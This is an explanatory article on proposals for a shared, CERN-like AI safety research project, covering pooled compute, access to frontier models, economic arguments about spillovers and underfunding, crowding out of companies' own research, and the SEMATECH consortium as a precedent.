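# A shared AI safety research project: pooled compute, access to models, and the division of work with the companies

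## What a shared AI safety research project would be

A shared AI safety research project is a proposed institution in which several governments, companies or universities would pool computing power, staff and access to the most capable AI models to study how to make such models safe. Most proposals imagine an international body, often patterned on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Nobody has yet built one at the scale its advocates propose.

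The idea of a shared project responds to the concentration of resources in a few competing companies, called developers or labs, which train the most capable models, control much of the hardware and employ many of the people who study the models' risks. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Its chart for October 2025 shows the United States with the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and the other six G7 countries with 79,000 combined. The underlying count comes from the research group Epoch AI and includes only the supercomputers Epoch could identify, so the shares are more reliable than the totals.

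Many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work because large models cost too much to run, according to *Compute Cluster*, the page where the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers free computing time. They also lack access to models that companies keep private. Even a university that can afford the chips cannot buy the right to study the inner workings of such a model.

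Every version of the proposal uses the terms frontier model, weights and compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, hundreds of billions of them or more. An automated training process sets these numbers, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train, run and study models.

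Safety research includes alignment research, which looks for ways to make a model do what its developers and users intend. Evaluation research measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it could help someone make a weapon. Interpretability research studies a model's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of AI scientists from many countries, instead divides the field by stage, into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release.

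### The AI Safety Project of 2023

The best-known design comes from Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models such a project would need, alongside academics from Oxford, Montréal, Stanford and elsewhere. They called their institution the AI Safety Project and gave it four ingredients:

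- a large supply of compute
- engineers able to run experiments at scale
- access to advanced models, under agreements with the leading developers
- leading experts in AI, AI safety and related fields, whom the project would recruit

These people would work together on how to build and deploy advanced AI so that it is reliable and harder to misuse. The proposal predicted that the compute, engineers and models would help attract strong researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on safety. It also predicted that information would spread faster within one community than between scattered groups.

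Ho and colleagues modelled the AI Safety Project on CERN and on ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that a group of governments is building in southern France. In both cases, states share the cost of a machine that none of them would readily pay for alone, though the two have very different records on budget and schedule. Ho and colleagues did not want to copy the intergovernmental legal form of CERN and ITER. An AI Safety Project need not be intergovernmental, since much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. A more important difference for what follows is that CERN's members own their accelerator, while the Safety Project would have to borrow its main instrument, the frontier model, from competing firms that guard it as a trade secret.

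Ho and colleagues suggested that the project could be started by actors already worried about frontier risks, such as the American and British governments, the AI labs and civil society groups. Membership should widen over time so that researchers and regulators around the world would recognise and use the results. The project would publish findings that bear on safety. As an incentive to join, members could collectively own other inventions with commercial value, or receive cheap licences to them.

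The Safety Project is the last of four institutions the paper describes, and the one with the narrowest job. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it, especially to societies that the market serves badly. The paper's table of functions and goals links safety research to only one of the four goals, safe development and use, and marks that link "maybe". The paper also allows for overlap between the institutions. A Commission could take on research, and a well-funded Collaborative could become a leading safety project.

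Ho and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. First, moving safety researchers into a separate institution might deprive them of the knowledge and influence that come from working where companies build the models. Joint appointments at a lab and the Project might reduce this problem. Second, developers might refuse to give the Project access to their models. They would have a strong commercial reason to do so, because a researcher with deep access might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership, compartmentalizing sensitive information and fitting access to the task. Work on evaluation methods often requires only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, while interpretability research needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

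The paper did not endorse such a project, saying it "remains to be seen" whether it would be the most effective route. It also asked whether it was worth pulling researchers away from the labs at all. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), the summary that Google DeepMind published that July, turned these doubts into two more workable questions: which elements of safety research are best done in collaboration and which by companies individually, and how a project could secure adequate access to the most capable models from all the relevant developers. The summary therefore allows for an answer that differs from one kind of research to another.

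Later statements of support have not settled either point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that all nations and companies have an interest in collaborating, even as competitors, but limits this claim to "certain safety research". It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on aviation safety.

### What counts as a shared safety project

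People have applied labels such as "CERN for AI" to many plans, not all of which are shared safety projects. A shared safety project meets three criteria. Its main work is safety research, which its own staff or visiting scientists carry out. At least two independent parties contribute compute, staff or access to models. All the contributors can use the results, and as a rule so can everyone else, except when findings are too dangerous to publish.

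A "CERN for AI" that trains frontier models may employ many safety researchers and still not qualify as a research project, because its main product is a model. It will usually have trouble sharing that model too, since anyone given the weights would also get the capability. A standards body decides what developers should do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and it would presumably use research, but research would not be its purpose. An auditor checks a particular company's model against some requirement. It may develop good tests along the way, but its client wants a verdict, often a confidential one. A grant fund can pool money from many sources, but the researchers it pays stay where they are and get no additional access to models.

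Existing institutions only partly fit this definition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and does safety research, grew out of a taskforce that Ho and colleagues had named in 2023 as a possible starting point for a multilateral effort. It clearly meets the research criterion and publishes a good deal, but one government runs and funds it, so it does not pool resources. Its Alignment Project comes closer because several parties now contribute. Werner (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* that the two companies had pledged new support for the programme in February 2026. But the programme mostly pays outside teams for their own projects, so it is closer to a grant fund than to a laboratory.

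The Center for AI Safety is also hard to classify, but for a different reason. It does its own research and lends outside safety researchers a cluster of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip than the H100. The cluster is a shared facility with users from many institutions, but a single organisation provides the machines, and using them doesn't give researchers access to any company's private models. It is also very small compared with the roughly one million chips in the American count.

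The European Union's RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, pools resources for researchers, but its purpose is to support the use of AI in science, not AI safety research. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission launched the scheme in October 2026. Organisations pledge advanced models, computing capacity, data or training, and Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to do so. The scheme shows that some developers will promise models to a common research programme. However, developers still choose which model to offer and how much access to give, and a safety researcher needs far more choice of model and deeper access than a chemist who uses AI as an assistant.

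### Variants of the idea

The phrase "CERN for AI" predates the AI Safety Project. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested it publicly at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, and it could still mean training frontier models, building socially useful applications or doing fundamental research, including on safety. Stanford HAI (2022), the university's institute for human-centred AI, developed a proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which would conduct AI research in general, have a laboratory at an established university and also support international collaborations.

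Two proposals from 2023 dealt with the access problem by removing the developers' power to refuse. In May the American policy writer Samuel Hammond called for a national effort in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and to work together on safety. It would build its own air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, and the riskiest training runs could take place only there. Academics would get testbeds for studying the insides of large models. The testbeds are close to a shared safety project, but the rest of the plan goes well beyond one, because Hammond also wanted the state to pay for models far more powerful than companies would find profitable, in order to see their dangers early. Membership would be limited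 to the United States.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went further and proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to train advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. States would join by treaty and ban everyone else from training runs above a limit, which the paper suggested setting at 10^24 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Members would pool leading scientists and compute in one highly secure facility, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories, and share the benefits. The companion policy paper *Taking control* (2023) describes the consortium as "the world's unified AGI safety project" and gives it two further jobs, policing the limit and responding to emergencies. Safety research is central to the proposal,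 but the consortium would vet results before releasing them even to researchers from member countries, because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more capable. The MAGIC paper also left aside whether states would agree to the ban, on which the whole design depends.

Elliot Jones examined the version closest to the AI Safety Project in a chapter for Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. He considered a CERN-like body that would do safety research but build no frontier systems. It would need its own data centres, steady funding, and privileged access to companies' models and training data. Governments would be members, as they are of CERN, where each member state has one vote on the council and sends two delegates, one representing the government and one representing its scientists. Jones thought the body might be well placed to broker access and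 to compare models across companies, which no single lab can do. But he noted that it would depend on those companies for information they prefer to keep private, unless the law required them to share it.

Most of the later plans call for building models, partly because an institution that trains its own frontier model does not have to ask for access to somebody else's. National ambition matters at least as much. The Brussels think tank ICFG wants a European CERN for AI with a budget of €35 billion and trustworthy AI as its core scientific mission. ICFG would put the researchers in one hub and the compute in one to five others, accept private co-funding after screening, and admit like-minded countries from outside the EU. The plan includes a serious safety programme, but ICFG argues for it largely on the grounds of Europe's competitiveness and its wish for Europe to have its own models. CESAER's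 *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a similar case that Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens made in February 2026 for a single centre that would restore the continent's technological sovereignty.

Abecassis and colleagues extend the same reasoning to "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have real AI talent but could not match the United States or China on their own. These countries would pool compute, researchers and data to train competitive models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, put his name to both this plan and the 2023 paper. The same people can therefore favour both a safety project and a model-building one, though the two would compete for much the same chips and staff.

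Miles Brundage, another co-author of the 2023 paper, would do the two in sequence. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that first develops secure chips and data centres together, then pools its safety research and agrees on a plan, and only after that builds AI beyond human level and distributes the benefits. The safety stage would itself be a shared safety project if the coalition published its findings. Brundage says much remains open, including which countries would take part and what would persuade companies to join.

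In the newest proposals, the safety research is harder to separate from control over the technology. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens as its precedent and addresses leaks and emergencies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) borrows from Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly ran communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to chip production, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would fund the project, host its data centres and stop training frontier models anywhere else, while one or more existing companies developed the AI under contract. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone,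 but releasing a model's weights would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders.

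## The case for: safety knowledge that benefits everyone is underfunded

Ho and colleagues made the economic case for a shared project in a footnote to the 2023 proposal. They wrote that AI safety is a public good and so "may be underfunded by default", and that collective contributions to a joint project could address this. People can use a public good, such as street lighting, without paying for it and without leaving less for anyone else. The same is true of a published method for detecting when a language model is lying.

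The argument for a shared project is that safety findings help rival developers and the public as well as the developer that paid for them, so each developer does less safety research than would be worthwhile for everyone together. Some of the work also needs more compute, engineers or data than an outside group can get on its own. Pooling would keep teams from repeating the same work, and a well-known independent body would attract good researchers and produce findings that people outside the companies could trust.

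### How the benefits reach people who did not pay

Economists call the part of a research benefit that others get for free a spillover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects large spillovers from safety research because it produces mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machinery. Many of its fields are also only a few years old, so one group's discovery can become everyone's starting point. Trout infers this from economists' findings on other intangible assets and gives no measured value for AI safety. Spillovers must also vary a good deal between projects, because a filter tuned to one company's model may be of little use to a competitor, and a developer can keep a method secret.

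Much of the benefit of safety knowledge goes to people who are neither developers nor customers. Companies have less reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, which harms the victim but does not show up in the developer's accounts. A developer would underinvest in preventing such harm even if no rival ever copied its methods.

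Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and collects good practice. Trout expects AI developers to face the same problem. The nuclear case shows that competitors can build a common safety body, but they did so only after an accident and with the backing of a regulator that could revoke licences.

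### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how spillovers lead to low spending. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what developers spend.

Suppose that n developers each spend r on safety research. Each developer's net gain is v·ln(own research + s × the others' research) minus the cost of its own research, where v is the value it places on safety. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of research worth less than the one before. The spillover s runs from 0, where rivals' research is of no use to a developer, to 1, where it is as useful as the developer's own.

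A developer acting alone keeps spending until one more unit of research brings in only one more unit of gain. If all of them spend r, each can use r(1 + (n−1)s) units of research, and one more unit of its own is worth v divided by that quantity. Setting this equal to 1 gives

r = v / (1 + (n−1)s).

Developers that decide jointly also count each unit's value to the others, which makes the unit 1 + (n−1)s times as valuable. The spillover term then cancels, and each developer spends r = v.

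With v = 100, three developers and a spillover of s = 0.5, each developer spends 50 if it decides alone and 100 if they decide jointly. If rivals could use all of a developer's research (s = 1), each would spend only 33 alone. If they could use none of it (s = 0), each would spend 100 either way, so there would be nothing to gain from an agreement.

"Underfunded" here means that research worth paying for does not get done. A developer acting alone ends up with 100 units of usable research, whatever the spillover. At s = 0.5, it does 50 units itself and gets the other 50 from its two rivals, so the spillover saves it money without leaving it less informed. If the developers acted jointly, each would have 200 units to use and would be better off by about 19 after paying its larger bill.

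The model so far leaves out the public. Suppose that people outside the industry together gain 300·ln(the same usable research), as much as the three developers combined. The best level of spending is then 200 per developer, twice what the developers would choose even in perfect agreement. This is a reason for governments or charities to pay part of the cost, even if the companies ran a joint laboratory.

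### When competitors do more research together

The illustration assumes that a rival's research never harms a developer. In most industries it can, because it makes the rival a stronger competitor. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyzes two competing firms when each firm's research can both help and harm the other.

In the model, two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is total output. Each firm first chooses an amount of research, x, and then how much to produce. Research costs γx²/2 and lowers production costs, so that firm i makes each unit for A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xⱼ is the other firm's research and β is the spillover. In the second stage, a rival's research changes a firm's output in proportion to 2β − 1. The firm therefore gains on balance only if the spillover is above one half, because below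 that it loses more from facing a lower-cost competitor than it gains from the research that leaks to it.

Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect on each other, and each does

x = (a−A)(2−β) / [4.5bγ − (2−β)(1+β)].

Firms that choose it jointly, while still competing for customers, each do

x = (a−A)(1+β) / [4.5bγ − (1+β)²].

The joint amount is larger exactly when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, when the spillover β is above one half. The table applies the two formulas with a − A = 100 and bγ = 2, values chosen only to show the pattern.

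| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 16.8 |
| 0.50 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.75 | 18.3 | 29.5 |

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected part of their ranking for small spillovers. When the spillover is 0.4 or below, the firms come closest to the socially best amount of research by competing in everything. The threshold of one half did not change. They also note that the spillover depends on the type of research and how firms organize it. General, early-stage research leaks more than applied development, and firms can raise the spillover between themselves to 1 by working in one integrated laboratory. With the numbers above, the joint formula gives 40 at β = 1, which is more research than separate firms would do at any spillover. An agreement that only coordinates research budgets can therefore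 reduce research, while a laboratory whose members share everything increases it.

Firms often do joint and separate research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models this case and finds that the two kinds reinforce each other. In the model, joint research makes up 20% to 80% of the total, and its share grows with the spillover. This favours a shared project that works alongside in-house research, provided that developers do not cut their own research because someone else now does it.

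Safety research only partly resembles cost-cutting research. Some of it makes an AI model more useful to customers, and the 1988 model fits that work well, because a developer that gives such a method away helps its competitor. Other findings prevent disasters. A developer that teaches another how to stop an AI model from helping to make a weapon probably loses few sales and protects a reputation they share. For this second kind of research, the threshold should be well below one half, and the simpler model above may be the better guide. The 1988 analysis, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called "very partial", also covers only the welfare of producers and consumers, so it leaves out the bystanders who matter most in the argument about AI.

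### Whether competition leaves safety research short

Theorists have generally expected competition to make the shortfall worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a familiar result that racing companies underinvest in safety. It cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. It also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more companies moves resources towards speed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that the companies could avoid a race to the bottom by collaborating on safety research. It quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

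However, a lot of safety work helps sell products. Models that hallucinate, or make things up, are hard to use in finance, and a company that solved the problem would win customers, as Trout points out. This kind of research doesn't need funding from a public institution, and the market may even pay for too much of some of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The competing firms generally invested more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the model provider could invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit of its spending. Frontier developers are in the provider's position whenever other businesses build on their models.

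The claim of underfunding is therefore strongest for rare, severe accidents, which customers do not see and competitors do not advertise against. The direct evidence is only suggestive. Trout cites press reports that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, as well as OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer people chose "much more" when the question gave biased decisions as one example of such research, which fits the idea that they saw catastrophic risks as the neglected part. But an opinion survey cannot show how large the gap is.

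Safety effort varies widely between companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The grades are a rough guide to who contributes knowledge, because most of the 37 indicators concern company practice and only a few concern research. But they suggest that a few developers produce much of the safety knowledge that the rest could use.

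### How much safety research there is, and who does it

Published safety research has grown fast. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts only papers at the three largest machine learning conferences, and found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count had already reached 999, or 8.3% of accepted papers, before NeurIPS, the last of the three that year. Philanthropic funding has grown too. The grant adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

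Judging by these numbers, safety research in general does not seem short of attention, but the growth has gone to a few topics. In Silva's count, 72% of safety papers concern interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of 2,182 deal with dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, models that scheme against their users, or control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its owners. University groups can study the popular topics on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and this may explain part of the pattern. Conference counts also exaggerate it, since much safety work appears only as preprints, company reports and blog posts.

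Silva examined a different gap, testing whether safety research deals with racial harm. None of the 2,182 papers in her study named Black communities in its abstract. More funding alone would not correct this, and a shared project would have to decide whose safety to study.

Most people who write safety papers work outside the frontier companies. Of about 2,300 safety papers whose text was available, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* links only about 600 to a known safety organisation, company or funder, which is probably a slight undercount. For 2026, it links 150 of 954. No single institution dominates. The training programme MATS led 48 papers, the Montréal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Company researchers appear more often as co-authors, with Google DeepMind's on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

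Companies have more influence than these counts imply. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, using a broader definition of safety research that included reliability and bias. The universities produced 795 such papers and the companies 383, but other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than any university's. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' published research and 12% of the universities'.

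So developers do publish a good deal, and an advocate of the public-good argument has to explain why they give away what they could keep. Part of the answer is that publishing a finding takes little extra work once it exists. Published findings also don't show what a company never looked for. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an earlier count by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That is a substantial body of work, but it averages less than one paper per company a month.

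The share of the companies' research that goes to safety is unknown. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, tried to estimate it from the titles of 378 company publications and found a falling share at Anthropic. Readers objected that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. A more basic problem is that the companies publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders don't know how much research they do in total. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public AI research of all kinds fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. If that continues, others will learn less from the companies' research, and a project that requires its members to share will add more.

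### Work that is too large for one group

A second kind of underfunding arises when an experiment is all or nothing. Suppose an experiment costs 60 and each of five research groups values the result at 20. Together they value it at 100, so it is worth doing, but no group will pay for it alone, and half an experiment may be worth nothing. A common fund solves the problem if the groups can agree on who pays.

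A lack of data may limit outside safety research more than a lack of compute. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies hold full records of how people use their models, internal reports of failures, and the data behind the final stages of training. They found that 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, persuasion or misinformation. Money alone cannot get universities the companies' data, so a shared project would help here only if developers had agreed to supply it.

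The growth in conference papers also shows how much small groups can do without a shared project. The argument from scale therefore applies only to a limited set of experiments, such as training several large models that differ in one respect, or testing a safeguard on the newest model with as much computing time as a determined attacker would use.

Trout proposes another way to reach the necessary scale. The law would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they owned together. The insurer would have a reason to fund safety research, and no developer could leave the others to pay for it. Trout concedes that the insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products. A publicly funded project could take on that research.

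### Duplication and replication

Pooling should also reduce wasted effort, although d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's result suggests that less duplication doesn't necessarily mean more research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and classed 95.4% of them as not engaging with the other field. They warn that separate fields can reinvent each other's concepts. Two companies that keep their failures private can waste much more effort than these researchers, who at least publish, because neither company can learn that the other has already tried an approach and given it up.

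Some repetition is useful, however. In the two counts of conference papers described above, two teams did much the same work in the same year. Both found about 6% for 2025, which makes the figure more believable than either count would have alone. But both teams used DeepSeek models to sort the papers and could share those models' mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The teams differ on finer questions. One found 55 papers on dangerous-capability tests and the other found 11, and the different years and conferences they covered don't fully explain the gap. A single pooled count would have hidden this uncertainty. A shared project would save the most by ending secret duplication, but it should still budget for independent teams to repeat its important experiments.

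### Talent and trust

Ho and colleagues hoped that an international project would draw in people who would not otherwise work on safety. According to the publication figures, many researchers have entered the field without such a project, most of them from outside the established safety organisations. Prestige may matter less to them than a chance to work on models and data they cannot get elsewhere. Recruiting safety researchers from the companies would add less, since it would mostly move existing work.

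The argument from trust is stronger. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to play down problems in their own products, and Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships typically give academics narrow access and let the company approve what they publish. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reassuring result means the model is safe or the reporting was selective. Regulators and rival companies would give more weight to findings from a body that had several funders and the right to publish bad news.

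Even if such a body were independent, it might not get enough information to judge. The Future of Life Institute asked nine developers to answer a survey for its index, and five did. None of the three companies with failing grades replied.

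## The case against: lost closeness to developers, free riding and the spread of dangerous knowledge

Even if the world does too little safety research, a shared project might not increase the total. The project could take experienced people away from the companies that build the models, and the companies could cut their own research in response. Its findings, or the models it borrowed, could reach people who would misuse them. A body that answers to many governments could take so long to plan an experiment that the developer replaces the model first. Chip makers, physicists and geneticists have all run large joint projects, and their experience is relevant to these objections.

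### Taking researchers away from the models

Ho and colleagues worried that a separate project would distance safety researchers from model development. Each company also needs some experts of its own. A researcher inside a company can watch a training run, question the engineer who chose the data and test a model months before its release. She can also argue against releasing it. An outside institution may get the model eventually, but it has no part in the decision to release it.

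The spillover model from the previous section gives a rough way to weigh the loss. Suppose again that there are three developers and that each can use half of a rival's research. One unit of in-house research then gives the industry 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 units of knowledge, while one unit at the shared project gives 3, since all three developers can use it fully. Moving a researcher to the project therefore adds to the industry's knowledge if she stays at least two thirds as productive. With n developers and a spillover of s, the break-even level is (1 + (n−1)s)/n. For three developers, that is 47% at s = 0.2 and 87% at s = 0.8, so the objection is strongest for research that companies already publish and weakest for work they would keep secret. The calculation leaves out the researcher's influence on her employer's decisions, which publishing her work elsewhere would not replace.

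Besides joint appointments, Ho and colleagues suggest that lab researchers could advise the Project. The nearest precedent for sharing staff is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that about 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for 6 to 30 months each. Several executives told government auditors that the consortium's technology spread most easily through direct contact, and that lending staff had been useful. Similar loans would let a safety project learn how developers work without taking their staff permanently.

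Small companies found it harder to take part in SEMATECH. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. AI developers with few safety staff would face the same problem, though they might have the most to learn. Secrecy would also be harder to manage than it was at SEMATECH, which neither designed nor sold chips, so an engineer on loan could be useful without revealing the employer's next product. A safety researcher on loan would be useful partly because she knew her employer's unreleased model, and she would be working with people from its rivals.

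The project would not have to recruit mainly from the companies, because most people who write safety papers work elsewhere, as the counts in the previous section show. But far fewer outsiders have run experiments at the scale of a frontier model, so the objection still applies to those senior engineers. Ho and colleagues add that the objection may matter less if AI safety becomes a separate profession from model development.

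### Why developers might do less themselves

Even if developers keep all their safety staff, they may see less reason to pay for research that someone else now does. Economists call this crowding out, and a small change to the spillover model shows how large the effect could be.

Add an outside project that does G units of research, all of it usable by every developer. Each developer's net gain becomes

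v·ln(own research + s × the others' research + G) − own research.

As before, a developer keeps spending until its usable research reaches v. If each developer spends r, then r(1 + (n−1)s) + G = v, so

r = (v − G) / (1 + (n−1)s).

The table uses the earlier numbers: v = 100, three developers and a spillover of 0.5.

| Size of the outside project (G) | In-house research per developer | Research each developer can use | Total research done |
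|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

With G = 60, each developer cuts its own research from 50 to 20. It then has 20 units of its own, 20 from its two rivals and 60 from the project, for a total of 100, the same as before. Together the developers drop 90 units of research. If taxpayers paid for the project, they would have spent 60 to save the companies 90, and nobody would know anything new. In this model the project adds knowledge only once it is larger than 100, and by then the developers have stopped doing safety research.

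A legal minimum would prevent this result. If the law made each developer keep doing 50 units of safety research, each would have 50 + 50 + 60 = 160 units to use. But a regulator would need a way to tell safety research from product development labelled as safety research.

The result also depends on the project's work substituting for the developers' own. If the project instead builds tools or test sets that make each unit of in-house research 1.6 times as useful, each developer keeps spending 50. The next unit adds 1.6 times as much knowledge, but the developer already has 1.6 times as much, and with a logarithm the two effects cancel. Usable research rises from 100 to 160.

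Sharing research can even increase in-house research. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* describes companies that must complete several preliminary projects before starting profitable work of their own. To use invented numbers, suppose each of two companies must spend 60 on preliminary work and 50 on its own project to earn 90. Neither will start, because each would lose 20. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 30 + 50 = 80 and makes a profit of 10, so both do in-house research they would otherwise have skipped.

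The project could also choose questions that developers would not pay to answer, so it would displace little in-house work. As discussed in the previous section, the case for public money is strongest for rare, severe accidents, and crowding out should be weakest there too.

Members of a joint project may also free ride. If each decides how much to give and all can use the results, each has a reason to wait for the others. In the previous section's numerical example, this is the case where the spillover is 1 and each of the three developers spends only 33. Flamm and Wang's survey of the theory finds that, of the arrangements economists have studied, a joint venture with voluntary funding produces the least effective research and one with jointly agreed funding the most, so a shared project needs binding contributions.

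SEMATECH charged each member 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and required two years' notice from anyone leaving. To reserve some benefits for members, it at first made suppliers who developed equipment with its help wait a year before selling it to non-members. It suspended this rule in 1991 after critics objected. A safety project could hardly copy the rule, because the public needs careless developers to use the project's findings too.

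### What SEMATECH's members did with their own research

SEMATECH is the best available test of crowding out, because economists have tried to measure how its members' research spending changed. Its budget was about $200 million a year, of which the US Department of Defense paid nearly half. Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations for the consortium. If it committed companies to useful research that they would otherwise have left to others, members' total research spending could have risen by up to $100 million a year, the amount of their dues. If it kept its 14 members from duplicating each other's research, their spending should have fallen.

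Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, and allowed for each company's usual spending, its age and conditions in each year. Members spent less on research than the comparison predicted, by roughly 1.4% of sales. In 1991 this amounted to about $300 million, or 9% of the research done by the companies in the sample. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members about their research spending. Of the five that replied, three said their total research budget had not changed, so their dues had come out of other research, and two said they now spent less.

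Flamm and Wang later rechecked the data and found serious mistakes. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been a fall of 0.01. When the calculation gave larger companies more weight, the fall was 1.53 points, so the result depended heavily on how companies were weighted. Twelve of the 71 firms did not directly make or design chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates remained unstable. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research "somewhat".

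Irwin and Klenow interpreted the fall in spending as a sign that members had obtained the same knowledge more cheaply, which is a success for the companies. But it is a warning for anyone who wants more safety research in total, because a developer could spend the savings on making models more capable. Neither study can show how likely this is in AI.

SEMATECH's experience probably overstates how much a shared project would crowd out companies' own spending on safety research that customers do not pay for. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money supported projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Chip makers would have paid for much of this work anyway. Members also found the consortium useful enough to keep it going after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and they paid more than before.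 Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year.

### Safety research that tracks general capability

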